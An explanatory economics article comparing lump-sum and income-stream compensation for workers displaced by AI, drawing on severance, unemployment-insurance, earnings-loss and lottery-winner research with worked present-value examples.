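# Lump sums or income streams for compensating workers displaced by AI

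## What the choice between a lump sum and an income stream involves

A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the work has gone. Governments, employers and charitable funds can compensate such workers with a lump sum, paid once or in a few large instalments close together, or with an income stream, paid regularly over months, years or a lifetime. A hybrid scheme pays part of the money each way. The form of payment may matter as well as the amount, because it can affect how long the money lasts and how soon people return to work, and so their long-run wellbeing.

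Large-scale displacement by AI is a possibility to prepare for, although Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how AI has affected jobs so far or how it is most likely to affect them in the future. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) plans for scenarios ranging from a brief rise in unemployment to widespread, persistent joblessness. No study has yet compared lump sums with income streams among workers who lost their jobs to AI, so the evidence has to come from lottery winners, poor households in cash experiments, workers with severance pay, and workers displaced by trade.

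Suppose an insurance company moves a claims handler's work to an AI system, and a compensation fund offers her either $44,300 now or $1,000 a month for four years. The monthly payments add up to $48,000, but she would have to wait for most of that money, and a lump sum could start earning interest immediately. At an interest rate of 4% a year, the two offers have the same present value, which is what a series of future payments is worth as a single sum today. She might prefer the lump sum to pay for a nursing course, or the monthly payments to cover most of her rent. Many Americans with a workplace pension face a similar choice when they retire, and the US government's pension insurer, PBGC, tells them to consider their health, cost of living, savings and other income.

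### Once or regularly, fixed or contingent

Existing programmes differ in how often they pay and in whether the payments are fixed or contingent on later events, such as the worker staying unemployed or taking a lower-paid job.

Severance pay is a fixed sum that an employer pays once, at dismissal. It usually rises with years of service. According to *Compensating displaced workers* (Parsons, 2024), the most common formula is a set number of weeks' pay for each year, often one or two. Under that formula, the claims handler would get 15 to 30 weeks' pay after fifteen years, and she would keep all of it whether she found work immediately or never did. Parsons describes severance as "scheduled" insurance, meaning that the amount is based on the expected loss for a worker of that seniority rather than her actual loss.

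Unemployment insurance and wage insurance are both regular and contingent. Unemployment insurance pays benefits for a limited time while a person is out of work and looking for a job. Wage insurance pays displaced workers who have taken a new job at lower pay, covering part of the difference between their old and new pay.

Basic income is regular and fixed. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that promotes discussion of the idea, sets out five conditions in *About basic income*: the payment is periodic, in cash, to individuals, to everybody, and without a means test or work requirement. The first condition expressly excludes a one-off grant. Journalists use the term more loosely. In March 2026 two US nonprofits began the AI Dividend, which gives $1,000 a month for a year, with no conditions attached, to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities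 to AI. A news report called it a basic income programme, and BIEN (2026) objected that it does not meet the definition. The payment does not go to everybody, but it has the two features that matter here, since it arrives every month and nothing the recipient does will change it.

| | Amount fixed at the start | Amount contingent on later events |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Severance pay | A bonus for starting a new job by a deadline |
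| Regular payments | Basic income, the AI Dividend, a pension annuity | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance |

Who finances a scheme is a separate question from how it pays out. The International Growth Centre (IGC, 2025) presents a 2016 classification by Parsons that divides job displacement schemes into insurance and forced saving, each with a lump-sum type and a contingent type. Brazil shows why the person who gets the money may not notice whether it comes from insurance or saving. Employers there must pay 8% of each worker's wage into an account in the worker's name, which a dismissed worker can empty, and they must also pay severance. Gerard and Naritomi, in *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, count the two together as one lump sum because they study how the form of payment affects spending. Brazilian workers can also claim up to five monthly unemployment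 payments, so the country combines a lump sum with an income stream.

A capital stake, which is compensation in the form of shares or a fund, does not fit the table well. The worker receives the asset once, and it then yields an income that can rise or fall.

### When the form would make no difference

Suppose the claims handler can save and borrow freely at 4%, plans well and keeps to her plans, and knows what will happen. If she takes the cheque, she can bank it and draw $1,000 a month until it runs out after four years. If she takes the monthly payments, she can borrow $44,300 today and use the payments to repay the loan. Since both offers give her the same options, nothing about her later life, including when she goes back to work, should depend on which one she accepts, and the fund could pick whichever was easier to run.

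This benchmark holds only for fixed payments. A benefit that stops when she finds a job reduces what she gains by taking one, and she can't offset that by borrowing from a bank.

*Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Chetty, 2008) models how hard an unemployed person looks for work. If credit and insurance markets are perfect, a little extra cash raises the value of having a job and the value of not having one by the same amount, so the person searches as hard as before. At the other extreme, extra cash matters a good deal to someone who spends all her income each week, because it relieves the pressure to take the first job available. Real workers fall between these extremes, and the case for one form of payment over another depends on how, and how far, their situation differs from the one with perfect markets.

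### Six ways in which real workers depart from it

Banks are reluctant to lend to someone who has just lost a job. A person who cannot borrow against future income is under a liquidity constraint, meaning she can spend only the cash she has. Chetty reports that nearly half of job losers in the United States had no liquid wealth when they lost their jobs. This constraint favours the lump sum wherever a large expense now would pay off later. If the nursing course costs $20,000 up front, the cheque covers it at once, while with monthly payments she would have to save every one for twenty months. The constraint is a much weaker argument for a lump sum when the expenses are groceries and rent, because monthly payments can cover those as they come due.

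A lump sum can help people make an investment that they would struggle to save for out of regular payments. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared forms of payment in rural Kenya. One group of adults received about $500 each in two instalments two months apart, and another received $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for two years. The two are worth the same if future money is discounted at 8% a year. The researchers interpret the results using a model in which households cannot borrow and have no safe account that keeps up with inflation, so their savings lose value. Some households could start a business, but it costs more than their initial wealth plus one period's income. Those on monthly payments have to save up for it first, while those with the lump sum can start straight away.

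Difficulty in saving is therefore a reason to choose a lump sum for a particular purchase, such as a shop for a Kenyan farmer. If the farmer instead wants to eat better for two years, it is a reason to choose the stream, because she would have to keep a lump sum somewhere until she needed it. Saving is less of a problem for an American or European worker with an insured bank account, though inflation still erodes her balance and some welfare programmes turn away claimants who have savings.

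The clearest argument for regular payments is workers' weak self-control. A worker who has just lost her income for good ought to save most of a severance cheque. Gerard and Naritomi tracked the purchases of dismissed workers in the state of São Paulo and found that spending rose by about 35% at layoff, even though it later settled 14% below its old level. They explain this by present bias, a tendency to give the present extra weight beyond ordinary discounting. In their model, workers value any benefit that comes after the current month at 70% of what it would be worth today if they know they have this bias, and at 44% if they do not. Many workers seem to know. Most of the unemployment claimants the researchers interviewed did not want all their benefits at once, despite the financial advantage, and most of those cited the need to control their spending. An IGC summary of the research makes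 a point in favour of lump sums, which is that people who cannot hold on to a large sum may also be unable to build one up, and may need somebody else to save for them if they are to make a big one-off investment.

The claims handler does not know how long she will be out of work or what her next job will pay. If she and a colleague each leave with six months' pay, and he finds a job at the same salary after six weeks while she is still looking after eighteen months, the fund has paid him too much and her too little. Paying the same total in monthly instalments would not have helped, because the amount would still have been fixed in advance. This uncertainty therefore favours an income stream that continues only while the loss does. Shimer and Werning, in *Liquidity and Insurance for the Unemployed*, distinguish two purposes of support for the unemployed: giving people enough cash to keep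 their spending steady, and insuring them against a spell of unknown length. A lump sum can serve the first. In their simplest case, the best policy is a constant benefit during unemployment, funded by a constant tax during employment, with workers free to use their savings as they wish. For workers displaced by AI, the uncertainty is greater than usual because nobody can yet tell them whether their occupation will recover.

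Contingent payments have a cost, which is their effect on the incentive to work. If a new job pays $800 a week and the claims handler would lose a $400 benefit by taking it, she gains only $400. Economists call her response moral hazard, meaning a change in behaviour that the terms of a payment bring about. Fixed payments avoid it: with severance or a basic income she would gain the full $800, before tax. Chetty separates this effect from the effect of simply having more money. Write s for the effort she puts into searching, b for the weekly benefit, A for her cash and w for the wage on offer. Then

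∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

An extra dollar of unemployment benefit has the same effect on a worker's job search as an extra dollar of cash combined with a one-dollar wage cut. The cash makes her search less hard if she is short of money, and has no effect if she is not. The benefit also acts like a wage cut because she loses it when she starts work, and this too makes her search less hard. A severance cheque has only the cash effect. Chetty estimates that the cash effect accounts for about 60% of the extra time people spend unemployed when benefits rise, and regards that part as useful because it comes from people no longer having to rush. The estimate relies partly on comparing job losers who did and did not receive severance pay, which was not randomly assigned.

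Fixed payments do less to discourage work, but contingent payments can adjust when the size of the loss is uncertain. No scheme avoids this conflict entirely, because directing money to people who are still out of work also makes staying out of work pay better. The conflict would ease if jobs became scarce across the economy. Marinescu argues that discouraging work would then matter less, because there would be less work available.

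Finally, doubt about whether the payer will keep paying favours the lump sum. In *The Welfare Cost of Perceived Policy Uncertainty*, Luttmer and Samwick (2015) asked Americans about Social Security, the public pension. On average, they expected to receive only about 60% of the benefits promised under current law, and would have given up a further 6% of the promised amount for certainty. So a guaranteed 54 cents was worth about as much to them as a promised dollar. A new scheme for workers displaced by AI would have a shorter record than Social Security and perhaps a weaker source of funds. The AI Dividend started with $300,000, which covers twelve payments of $1,000 to 25 people but no administration, and its organisers hope that the big AI companies will contribute more. But a lump sum removes this doubt only once it has been paid. Parsons points out that severance falls due when the employer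 is under most strain, and a bankrupt firm may not be able to pay it.

### How researchers measure wellbeing

Evidence is needed to determine which of these departures matter most, and the answer may depend on which outcome researchers choose to measure. Earnings and spending are easy to count but leave out much of what compensation is for.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually given on a scale from 0 to 10. Mood is how people feel from day to day, so researchers ask them how happy or anxious they felt yesterday. To measure mental health, researchers ask how often people have had symptoms such as poor sleep or loss of interest in things, and add up the answers. The three tend to move together, but not always. Someone who has left a stressful job with a large cheque may enjoy most of her days and still think that her life has gone wrong. Researchers measure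 a fourth outcome, financial security, by asking about savings, debts and the ability to pay an unexpected bill.

Because these scales run over different ranges, studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. Suppose life satisfaction averages 6 out of 10 among people who received nothing, with an SD of 2, and 6.4 among people who received compensation. The effect is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2 SD. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to above about 58% of people. An effect of 0.5 SD would move them above about 69%.

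A larger effect in standard deviations (SD) in one country than in another may only mean that people's answers varied less there to begin with. A gain of 0.4 points is 0.2 SD where the SD is 2 points, but 0.4 SD where it is 1 point. The size of the payment also matters, since a gain of 0.2 SD from $500 is a very different result from the same gain from $500,000.

The timing of payments makes it hard to compare lump sums with streams. In Kenya, all the forms of payment improved mental health, and the lump sum improved it least. But most people on monthly payments had received money within the six weeks before their interview, while the lump-sum group had received theirs almost two years earlier. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a recent payment may have led people to report better mental health, or that lump-sum households were worried because they had put the money into ventures and had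 no more coming. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a single round of interviews. To compare long-run wellbeing fairly, they would also have to interview people again after the monthly payments had ended.

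## Working out the loss and converting it between a sum and an income

A compensation fund first needs to know how much the worker has lost, whether it pays a lump sum or an income. Her loss is the gap between what she earns after the layoff and what she would have earned if the job had lasted. Researchers estimate the second figure from the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs. Comparing her old pay with her new pay is not enough, because she would probably have had pay rises. Farber (2015), in *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, found that Americans who moved from one full-time job to another after a layoff in the 1980s earned about 9% less than before, while the pay of comparable workers who had not lost their jobs rose by about 4.5%. The full loss was therefore about 13%.

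### How much pay displaced workers lose

The classic estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993. The paper uses quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's workforce. It compares long-serving workers who stayed in their jobs with workers who had at least six years' service and left a firm that had shrunk by more than 30% from its late-1970s peak. The displaced workers' pay began to fall about three years before they left. Six years after leaving, they were still earning 25% less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year.

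Pennsylvania's weak labour market in the early 1980s explains only part of the result. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that long-term losses would have been 30% smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's. The worker's industry made a bigger difference. Five years after losing their jobs, people from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year in the dollars of the time, while people from finance and services, whose work was closer to the claims handler's, were losing $2,530.

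Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, use national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main sample is men aged 50 or under with at least three years' service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs at firms with 50 or more employees. They discount twenty years of lost earnings at 5% a year and express the total in years of former pay.

| | Job lost in an expansion | Job lost in a recession |
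|---|---|---|
| Loss in the first year, as a share of former pay | 25% | 39% |
| Yearly loss 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15% to 20% |
| Total loss over 20 years, in years of former pay | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The total averages 1.7 years' pay for men and 1.5 for women. It rises with the unemployment rate at the time of the layoff, from 1.4 years' pay when the rate is below 6% to 2.8 when it is above 8%. If AI displaced many people at once, a fund would therefore face more claims and a larger loss per claim. Payments based on losses in good times would then be too small.

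These figures may overstate the loss caused by layoffs, because firms may lay off their weaker workers first, and some of the gap would then have opened anyway. To test this, researchers compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at firms without them. Davis and von Wachter report that the results were very similar. The choice of comparison group matters more, since the estimated loss falls by about a quarter if the group also includes people who quit or lost jobs in smaller layoffs.

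Farber's evidence comes from a government survey that asks people every two years whether they have recently lost a job and what they earn now. It shows that losses grow with length of service. Compared with people who had been in the lost job for less than a year, the change in weekly earnings was worse by about 12% for those with three to ten years' service, 18% for 11 to 20 years, and 29% for more than 20. These figures control for age and education and cover only people who had found work again, some of it part-time.

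Survey estimates of lost earnings are usually smaller than those from earnings records. Farber explains that the survey records one week's pay for people with a job, so it misses the weeks without work that reduce a year's earnings. A comparison with pay just before the layoff also understates the loss if pay had already begun to fall. Jacobson and colleagues would have estimated a loss nearly 50% smaller if they had had only one year of earlier earnings.

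Long-serving workers lose more from lower pay in later jobs than from time out of work. Jacobson and colleagues included only people with some wages in every calendar year, so the 25% gap mostly reflects lower earnings among people who were working. Parsons also concludes that, for long-serving workers, the lower pay costs far more over a lifetime than unemployment does. Unemployment insurance is aimed at the loss from time out of work, which is the smaller part. Even Germany's generous, long-lasting benefits replace only a modest share of the total loss, according to a study that Davis and von Wachter cite.

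### Whether technology makes the loss larger

Workers who lose their jobs to technology seem to do worse than other displaced workers. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Braxton and Taska measured how quickly computer and software requirements spread through online job adverts for each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then matched the results to survey data on displaced workers. People from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most earnings. New jobs in their old line of work required skills they lacked, so they moved to lower-paid occupations that used the skills they had. If AI works in the same way, much of the loss will be lower pay that continues after workers find new jobs.

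In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a Goldman Sachs study of people who lost jobs in the occupations that technology has cut most sharply since 1980. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real earnings losses on starting a new job were more than 3% larger. In October, Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) described the bank's first results for people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They too took about a month longer to find work, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. AI did not necessarily cause these job losses, and it will take many years to learn whether the workers' pay recovers.

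Losses vary widely around these averages. In the earlier waves, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other workers displaced by technology. At the other end, Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, count 6.1 million American workers in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers have little capacity to adapt. Most are in clerical and administrative roles.

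The American pattern may not hold everywhere. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What happens to workers at firms that automate*, found that workers at Dutch firms lost 9% of one year's earnings over the five years after automation. This is far below the American figures, but the average includes people who kept their jobs. The Dutch loss also came from fewer days of work, whereas American losses come mainly from lower pay. A Dutch fund that copied an American formula could get both the amount and the timing wrong.

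### Losses in health and life satisfaction

A formula based on earnings omits some of the worst effects of losing a job. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the work histories of Pennsylvania men to death records from 1980 to 2006. According to Davis and von Wachter's summary of the results, death rates among mature men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s initially rose by as much as 100%, and were still higher than those of comparable workers twenty years later. If the difference lasted for life, it would shorten these men's lives by 1 to 1.5 years.

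Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case, because the recession was unusually deep in Pennsylvania, and they expect smaller effects in most other times and places. But studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher death rates in the years after displacement. Both countries have public health insurance, so losing an employer's health plan cannot fully explain the increase. These studies do not show how many of the deaths compensation would have prevented.

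Life satisfaction also falls when people lose their jobs. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. People who became unemployed reported a sharp drop in satisfaction and, on average, recovered only partially, even once they were working again. A payment that exactly replaced a worker's lost wages could therefore still leave her worse off.

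### Converting the loss into a sum or an income

Once the fund has a forecast of the loss in each year, it can work out the present value:

PV = L₁/(1 + r) + L₂/(1 + r)² + … + Lₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here PV is the present value, L₁ is the loss in the first year, L₂ the loss in the second, and so on up to Lₙ in the last year, n is the number of years, and r is the yearly discount rate. The formula treats each year's loss as falling at the end of the year. To turn the present value into a level income, the fund uses the annuity formula, in which A is the payment at the end of each year:

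A = PV × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose the claims handler is 45 and earned $70,000 a year. She is out of work for six months, which costs her $35,000, and then takes a job at $56,000, which costs her another $7,000 in the rest of that year. Her first-year loss is $42,000. If her pay never catches up, she loses $14,000 in each of the next 19 years, until she is 65. The losses add up to $308,000. At a real discount rate of 2%, meaning 2% above inflation, they are worth about $256,000 today, and at 5% about $201,000. Lower pay accounts for about 87% of the $256,000, and the six months without work account for the remaining $34,000 or so.

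At 2%, the $256,000 converts back to $15,700 a year for twenty years. This income has the same present value as her loss but different timing. She would be $26,300 short in the first year, then receive $1,700 a year more than she was losing. A hybrid of about $27,500 immediately and $14,000 at the end of each year fits her loss better. It costs the fund the same and leaves her with no gap once the first year's payment arrives. Because the calculation uses a real rate, the yearly payments also have to rise with prices. If they stayed at $15,700 while inflation ran at 2.5%, the last one would buy only what $9,600 buys today.

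The choice between 2% and 5% changes the lump sum by $55,000. A higher rate assumes the worker can earn more on the money. Suppose the fund pays her $201,000 and she puts it in a safe account that earns 2% above inflation. If she withdraws exactly the pay she has lost each year, the account runs out in the fifteenth year, when she is 59. If the aim is to let her replace her lost pay without taking risks, the right rate is the one she can safely earn, which may be very different from the rate implied by workers' own choices between cash and income.

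The claims handler's case is severe. Discounted at 5%, her loss is 2.9 years' pay, close to what Davis and von Wachter found for men who lost their jobs when unemployment was above 8%. For men aged 41 to 50, the average loss across all years was 1.8 years' pay, although Davis and von Wachter counted only 15 years of losses for that group. If she lost 25% of her pay in the first year and 10% in each later year, roughly as in an expansion, the present value of her loss at 2% would be about $125,000. So about half of the $256,000 comes from assuming that she lost her job at a bad time.

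### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the fund pays her $256,000 and the forecast turns out to be wrong. She might lose $42,000 in the first year and $14,000 in the second, then find a job that pays as much as her old one would have. Or she might never work again and lose the full $70,000 every year.

| What happens | Loss valued at 2% | Loss valued at 5% | Error in a $256,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
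| Pay stays $14,000 lower, as forecast | $256,000 | $201,000 | None |
| Equal pay after two years | $55,000 | $53,000 | $202,000 too much |
| Never works again | $1,145,000 | $872,000 | $888,000 too little |

The discount rate matters much less than her later career. Both of the other outcomes are plausible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 66.1% of the 3.3 million long-serving American workers who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026. Lichtenberg adds that among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. Of the displaced workers aged 25 to 54, 72.9% had a job again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64.

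The fund might not notice the problem in its accounts. If 100 workers like the claims handler lost their jobs, and 20 of them recovered within two years while five never worked again, the average loss would be about $260,000. Paying each worker $256,000 would cost the fund nearly as much as the group had lost. But the 20 who recovered quickly would receive more than four times their loss, and the five who never worked again would receive less than a quarter of theirs. Severance pay carries the same risk because it follows a schedule of expected losses.

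A guaranteed $15,700 a year would contain the same error, but most of the money would still be in the fund when the forecast proved wrong. If the rules allowed a review after two years, the fund could stop the payments to someone who had recovered and increase them for someone who had not. However, such a review would give people a reason to earn less.

### Tax and means-tested benefits

Two payments with the same present value can leave the worker with different amounts after tax. Suppose a government taxes income up to $80,000 a year at 10% and anything above that at 30%. The claims handler still earns $28,000 in the year of the layoff. If she receives the $256,000 that year too, most of it is taxed at 30%, and she keeps about $190,000. If she instead receives $15,700 a year on top of her new salary, all of it is taxed at 10%, and what she keeps is worth about $231,000 today, which is $41,000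 more.

The government could avoid this by spreading a lump sum over several years for tax purposes, or by exempting it. An exempt payment should be smaller, though, because she would have paid tax on the wages she lost. In this example, a tax-free $231,000 would fully replace her lost take-home pay, so a tax-free $256,000 would overpay her.

Means-tested benefits can widen the gap or reverse it, depending on whether they test savings or income. A lump sum in the bank counts as savings. Britain's Universal Credit, for example, has long been closed to people with more than £16,000, so a large cheque could disqualify a worker until she had spent most of it, including money she meant to live on in her fifties. Regular payments do less harm under a savings test if she spends them as they arrive, but under an income test they can reduce her benefits every month for twenty years. Lawmakers can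 exempt compensation in either form from these tests, but for a lump sum they also have to decide how long the exemption lasts and whether it covers the interest.

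## Whether large lump sums last: evidence from lottery winners

If the fund pays the claims handler $256,000 at 45, the money has to top up her wages until she is 65. Lottery winners offer the best evidence on whether people can make a large sum last, because some have won as much as she would receive and researchers have studied winners as long as 22 years after they won.

Lotteries also avoid a problem with most comparisons between richer and poorer people. People with more money tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but good health could cause both. Workers with large severance cheques also differ from those with small ones, since they have usually served longer. Among people with the same number of lottery tickets, chance alone decides who wins, so if the winners are more satisfied ten years later, the prize is very probably the reason. Researchers have to compare people with the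 same number of tickets because those who buy more win more often and may differ from everyone else in other ways.

### Life satisfaction 5 to 22 years after the draw

The most precise estimates come from Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*. In 2016 they surveyed Swedes who had played in lotteries between 1994 and 2011. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not shape their answers to suit the researchers. The 3,362 players who replied, 69% of those contacted, had won a total of $277 million after tax. The researchers had already published their analysis plan, which stopped them from picking the most striking results afterwards.

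Some of the players subscribed to Kombi, a monthly lottery. The researchers matched each winner of a large Kombi prize with four players who had not won, all of the same sex and birth year as the winner and with the same number of tickets. The other players had bought Triss scratch cards, some of which entitle the holder to draw a prize on a television show. Among these players, the researchers compared people who drew large prizes with people who drew smaller ones in the same year and from the same set of prizes.

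| Outcome | Effect of each $100,000 won | Statistically distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own finances | 0.067 SD | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 SD | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 SD | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 SD | No |

These effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 10, life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.93 points, so $100,000 raised it by about 0.07 points. A prize of $256,000 would raise it by about 0.18 points. These amounts are in 2011 dollars, so a prize of $256,000 today would have a smaller effect.

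These effects look larger when compared with those of ordinary income. A $100,000 prize spread over 20 years provides about $6,000 a year. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted the prizes in this way, the gain in life satisfaction was about as large as the usual gap between households whose incomes differ by that amount. The gains in happiness and mental health were only about a third of the corresponding gaps. The prizes therefore seem to have improved how people judged their lives more than how they felt from day to day.

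Satisfaction with finances accounts for most of the gain in life satisfaction, which shrank by 73% once the researchers controlled for it. They found no clear effect on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives, home or neighbourhood.

The gain in life satisfaction also lasted. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, it was 0.058 SD per $100,000, above the average for the whole sample. Winners are therefore unlikely to have got used to the money and returned to their old level of satisfaction. The figure does not prove that the benefit grows with time, because early winners may have differed from later ones. Satisfaction with finances faded somewhat over the years but remained above that of comparable players.

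That idea owes much to a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no statistically significant difference in happiness. But Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that the Illinois winners were happier by 0.014 SD per $100,000, which agrees with the 0.016 found in Sweden. The average Illinois prize was worth about $1.2 million, and with so few winners, the true effect of a prize that size could have been anything from a fall of about 0.4 SD to a rise of about 0.7. Detecting effects as small as the Swedish ones takes thousands of people.

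### Lump sums and monthly prizes from the same scratch card

Triss allows a direct comparison of the two forms of payment. Some winners go on the show to draw a lump sum from $7,000 to $700,000. Others draw two tickets for a monthly income, one setting the amount ($1,400 to $7,000) and the other setting how long it lasts (10 to 50 years). Both groups come from the same pool of card buyers, and neither chooses which kind of prize to play for. The survey reached 2,055 people from the lump-sum draws and 378 from the monthly ones.

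Lindqvist and colleagues found that larger prizes clearly raised wellbeing only among the lump-sum winners. The difference between lump-sum and monthly winners was statistically significant for life satisfaction, but not for happiness, mental health or satisfaction with finances. If weak self-control were the main danger, the monthly winners should have gained more, since they could not easily spend 25 years of income in one year.

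Lindqvist and colleagues compared larger with smaller prizes within each group, then tested whether an extra $100,000 made as much difference in one group as in the other, so their result does not show that monthly winners were less satisfied with their lives than lump-sum winners. Monthly prizes were also much larger, with an average present value of about $417,000 and none worth less than $100,000, while the average lump sum was about $42,000. The monthly estimate therefore measures the effect of adding money to an already large prize. The researchers warn that if someone's first $100,000 does more for her than her fifth, extra money will appear to do less for monthly winners even if the form of payment makes no difference.

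Chance could also explain the result. The researchers split the sample by sex, age, income, time since the win and type of prize, and tested four outcomes for each split, for a total of 20 tests. One should look significant by chance alone, and two did. The researchers conclude there is no strong evidence of differences between any of the groups.

The discount rate is another source of doubt. The researchers used 2% to value the monthly prizes, which makes $1,400 a month for 25 years worth about $330,000. At 5% it would be worth about $240,000. If the winners valued distant payments less than the 2% rate implies, the researchers overvalued the monthly prizes and so underestimated the effect of each $100,000 on those winners.

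The timing of the survey, however, should have favoured the monthly winners, as it may have in Kenya. Most of the Swedish monthly winners were probably still receiving money in 2016, whereas every lump-sum winner had received the whole prize at least five years earlier.

On balance, the Swedish comparison is evidence that income streams are not much better than lump sums, at least for people who already have enough to live on. It is too weak to show that lump sums are better.

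### How much less winners work

The form of payment made little difference to work either. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) used tax records to follow players of the same two lotteries, along with holders of savings accounts that award prizes by lot instead of paying interest. Winners earned less from the first year onwards. For every 100,000 kronor they won, their earnings before tax fell by about 1,150 kronor a year, and over ten years the lost earnings came to about 8% of the prize. A prize of a million kronor (roughly $140,000) cut the average working week by 1.3 hours and the share of winners in work by two percentage points.

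Lump-sum and monthly prizes reduced earnings by similar amounts per krona of present value, as the benchmark case in the first section predicts for people who can save and borrow freely. This suggests that an income stream need not discourage work more than a lump sum if the payments are fixed.

American winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners did. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, studied tax records for 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000, nearly all of them in a lump sum. They compared people who had already won with people who would win later. For each extra $100 of after-tax wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year. The comparable Swedish figure is $1.30. If the claims handler's household responded to $256,000 as the winners' households did, it would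 earn about $6,000 less a year on the American estimate and $3,300 less on the Swedish one.

Golosov and colleagues treated each prize as a yearly income spread over the rest of the winner's life. For each extra dollar of this income, households earned 52 cents less, paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 58 cents more. Earnings fell by 31 cents in the poorest quarter of households and 67 cents in the richest. But low-income winners were more likely to stop work completely. An extra $100,000 reduced winners' chance of having a job by about five percentage points in the poorest quarter and about two in the richest.

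Winners who stayed in work changed employers about as often as before, but an extra $10,000 a year made them about two percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying firm and about two points less likely to move to a higher-paying one. Golosov and colleagues suggest that they were giving up pay for better working conditions. Anyone who judged a compensation scheme only by workers' later earnings would count such a move as a failure, even if the worker was happier for it.

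#### Why the estimates differ

Comparing two lottery studies provides no good evidence that yearly payments discourage work less than lump sums. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s and received their prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years. For each extra dollar a year, winners earned about 11 cents less, compared with 52 cents in the study by Golosov and colleagues. Golosov and colleagues trace most of this gap to differences in measurement. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote counted prizes before tax, although tax took a large part of them, left out the earnings of winners' spouses, and used a discount rate of 10%. When Golosov and colleagues applied the same methods to their own winners, their estimate dropped from 52 cents to 13.

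Differences in measurement also explain much of the gap between the estimates for the United States and Sweden, where the most quoted figure is 14 cents. Golosov and colleagues calculated both countries' figures on the same basis.

| Earnings counted | Discount rate | Fall per extra dollar, US | Fall per extra dollar, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole household, before tax | 2.5% | 52 cents | 33 cents |
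| Winner only, before tax | 2.5% | 43 cents | 27 cents |
| Winner only, before tax | 1.5% | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner only, after tax | 1.5% | 41 cents | 14 cents |

Measuring earnings after tax halves the Swedish figure. Swedish taxes are high, so a person who gives up 100 kronor of pay loses much less than that in take-home income. Cesarini and colleagues found that winners made up some of the remaining loss through higher pension payments. Even on the same measure, the Swedish response is about 40% smaller than the American one. Golosov and colleagues warn against using one country's estimate to predict behaviour in another, so a fund in a third country would be wise to allow for a range of responses.

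### Whether winners squander the money

Two statistics that seem to confirm the popular belief that most lottery winners soon lose everything do not come from the research they were attributed to. ABC News' *Jackpot! ... That's a Good Thing, Right?* reported that 70% of people who suddenly become wealthy squander the money within a few years, and attributed the figure to the National Endowment for Financial Education (NEFE), an American nonprofit. In *Research Statistic on Financial Windfalls and Bankruptcy*, NEFE disowns the figure, which none of its research supports and which probably came from a remark at an expert meeting in 2001. A Fortune column by the investment adviser Edelman (2016) claimed that 44% of winners go broke within five years. The magazine later added a correction because the company credited with the study had never done one.

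Records of large prizes, however, suggest that winners spend the money slowly. According to Lindqvist and colleagues, earlier research found that the Swedish winners did so and put a substantial share into financial assets, often choosing low-risk bonds over shares. Golosov and colleagues compared two estimates of the extra unearned income the American winners used each year. It would have been about $7,500 if winners had spread their prizes evenly over the rest of their lives, while the investment income on their tax returns implied about $8,300. The estimates are close enough to suggest that the average winner was saving most of the money for later, at least in the first few years.

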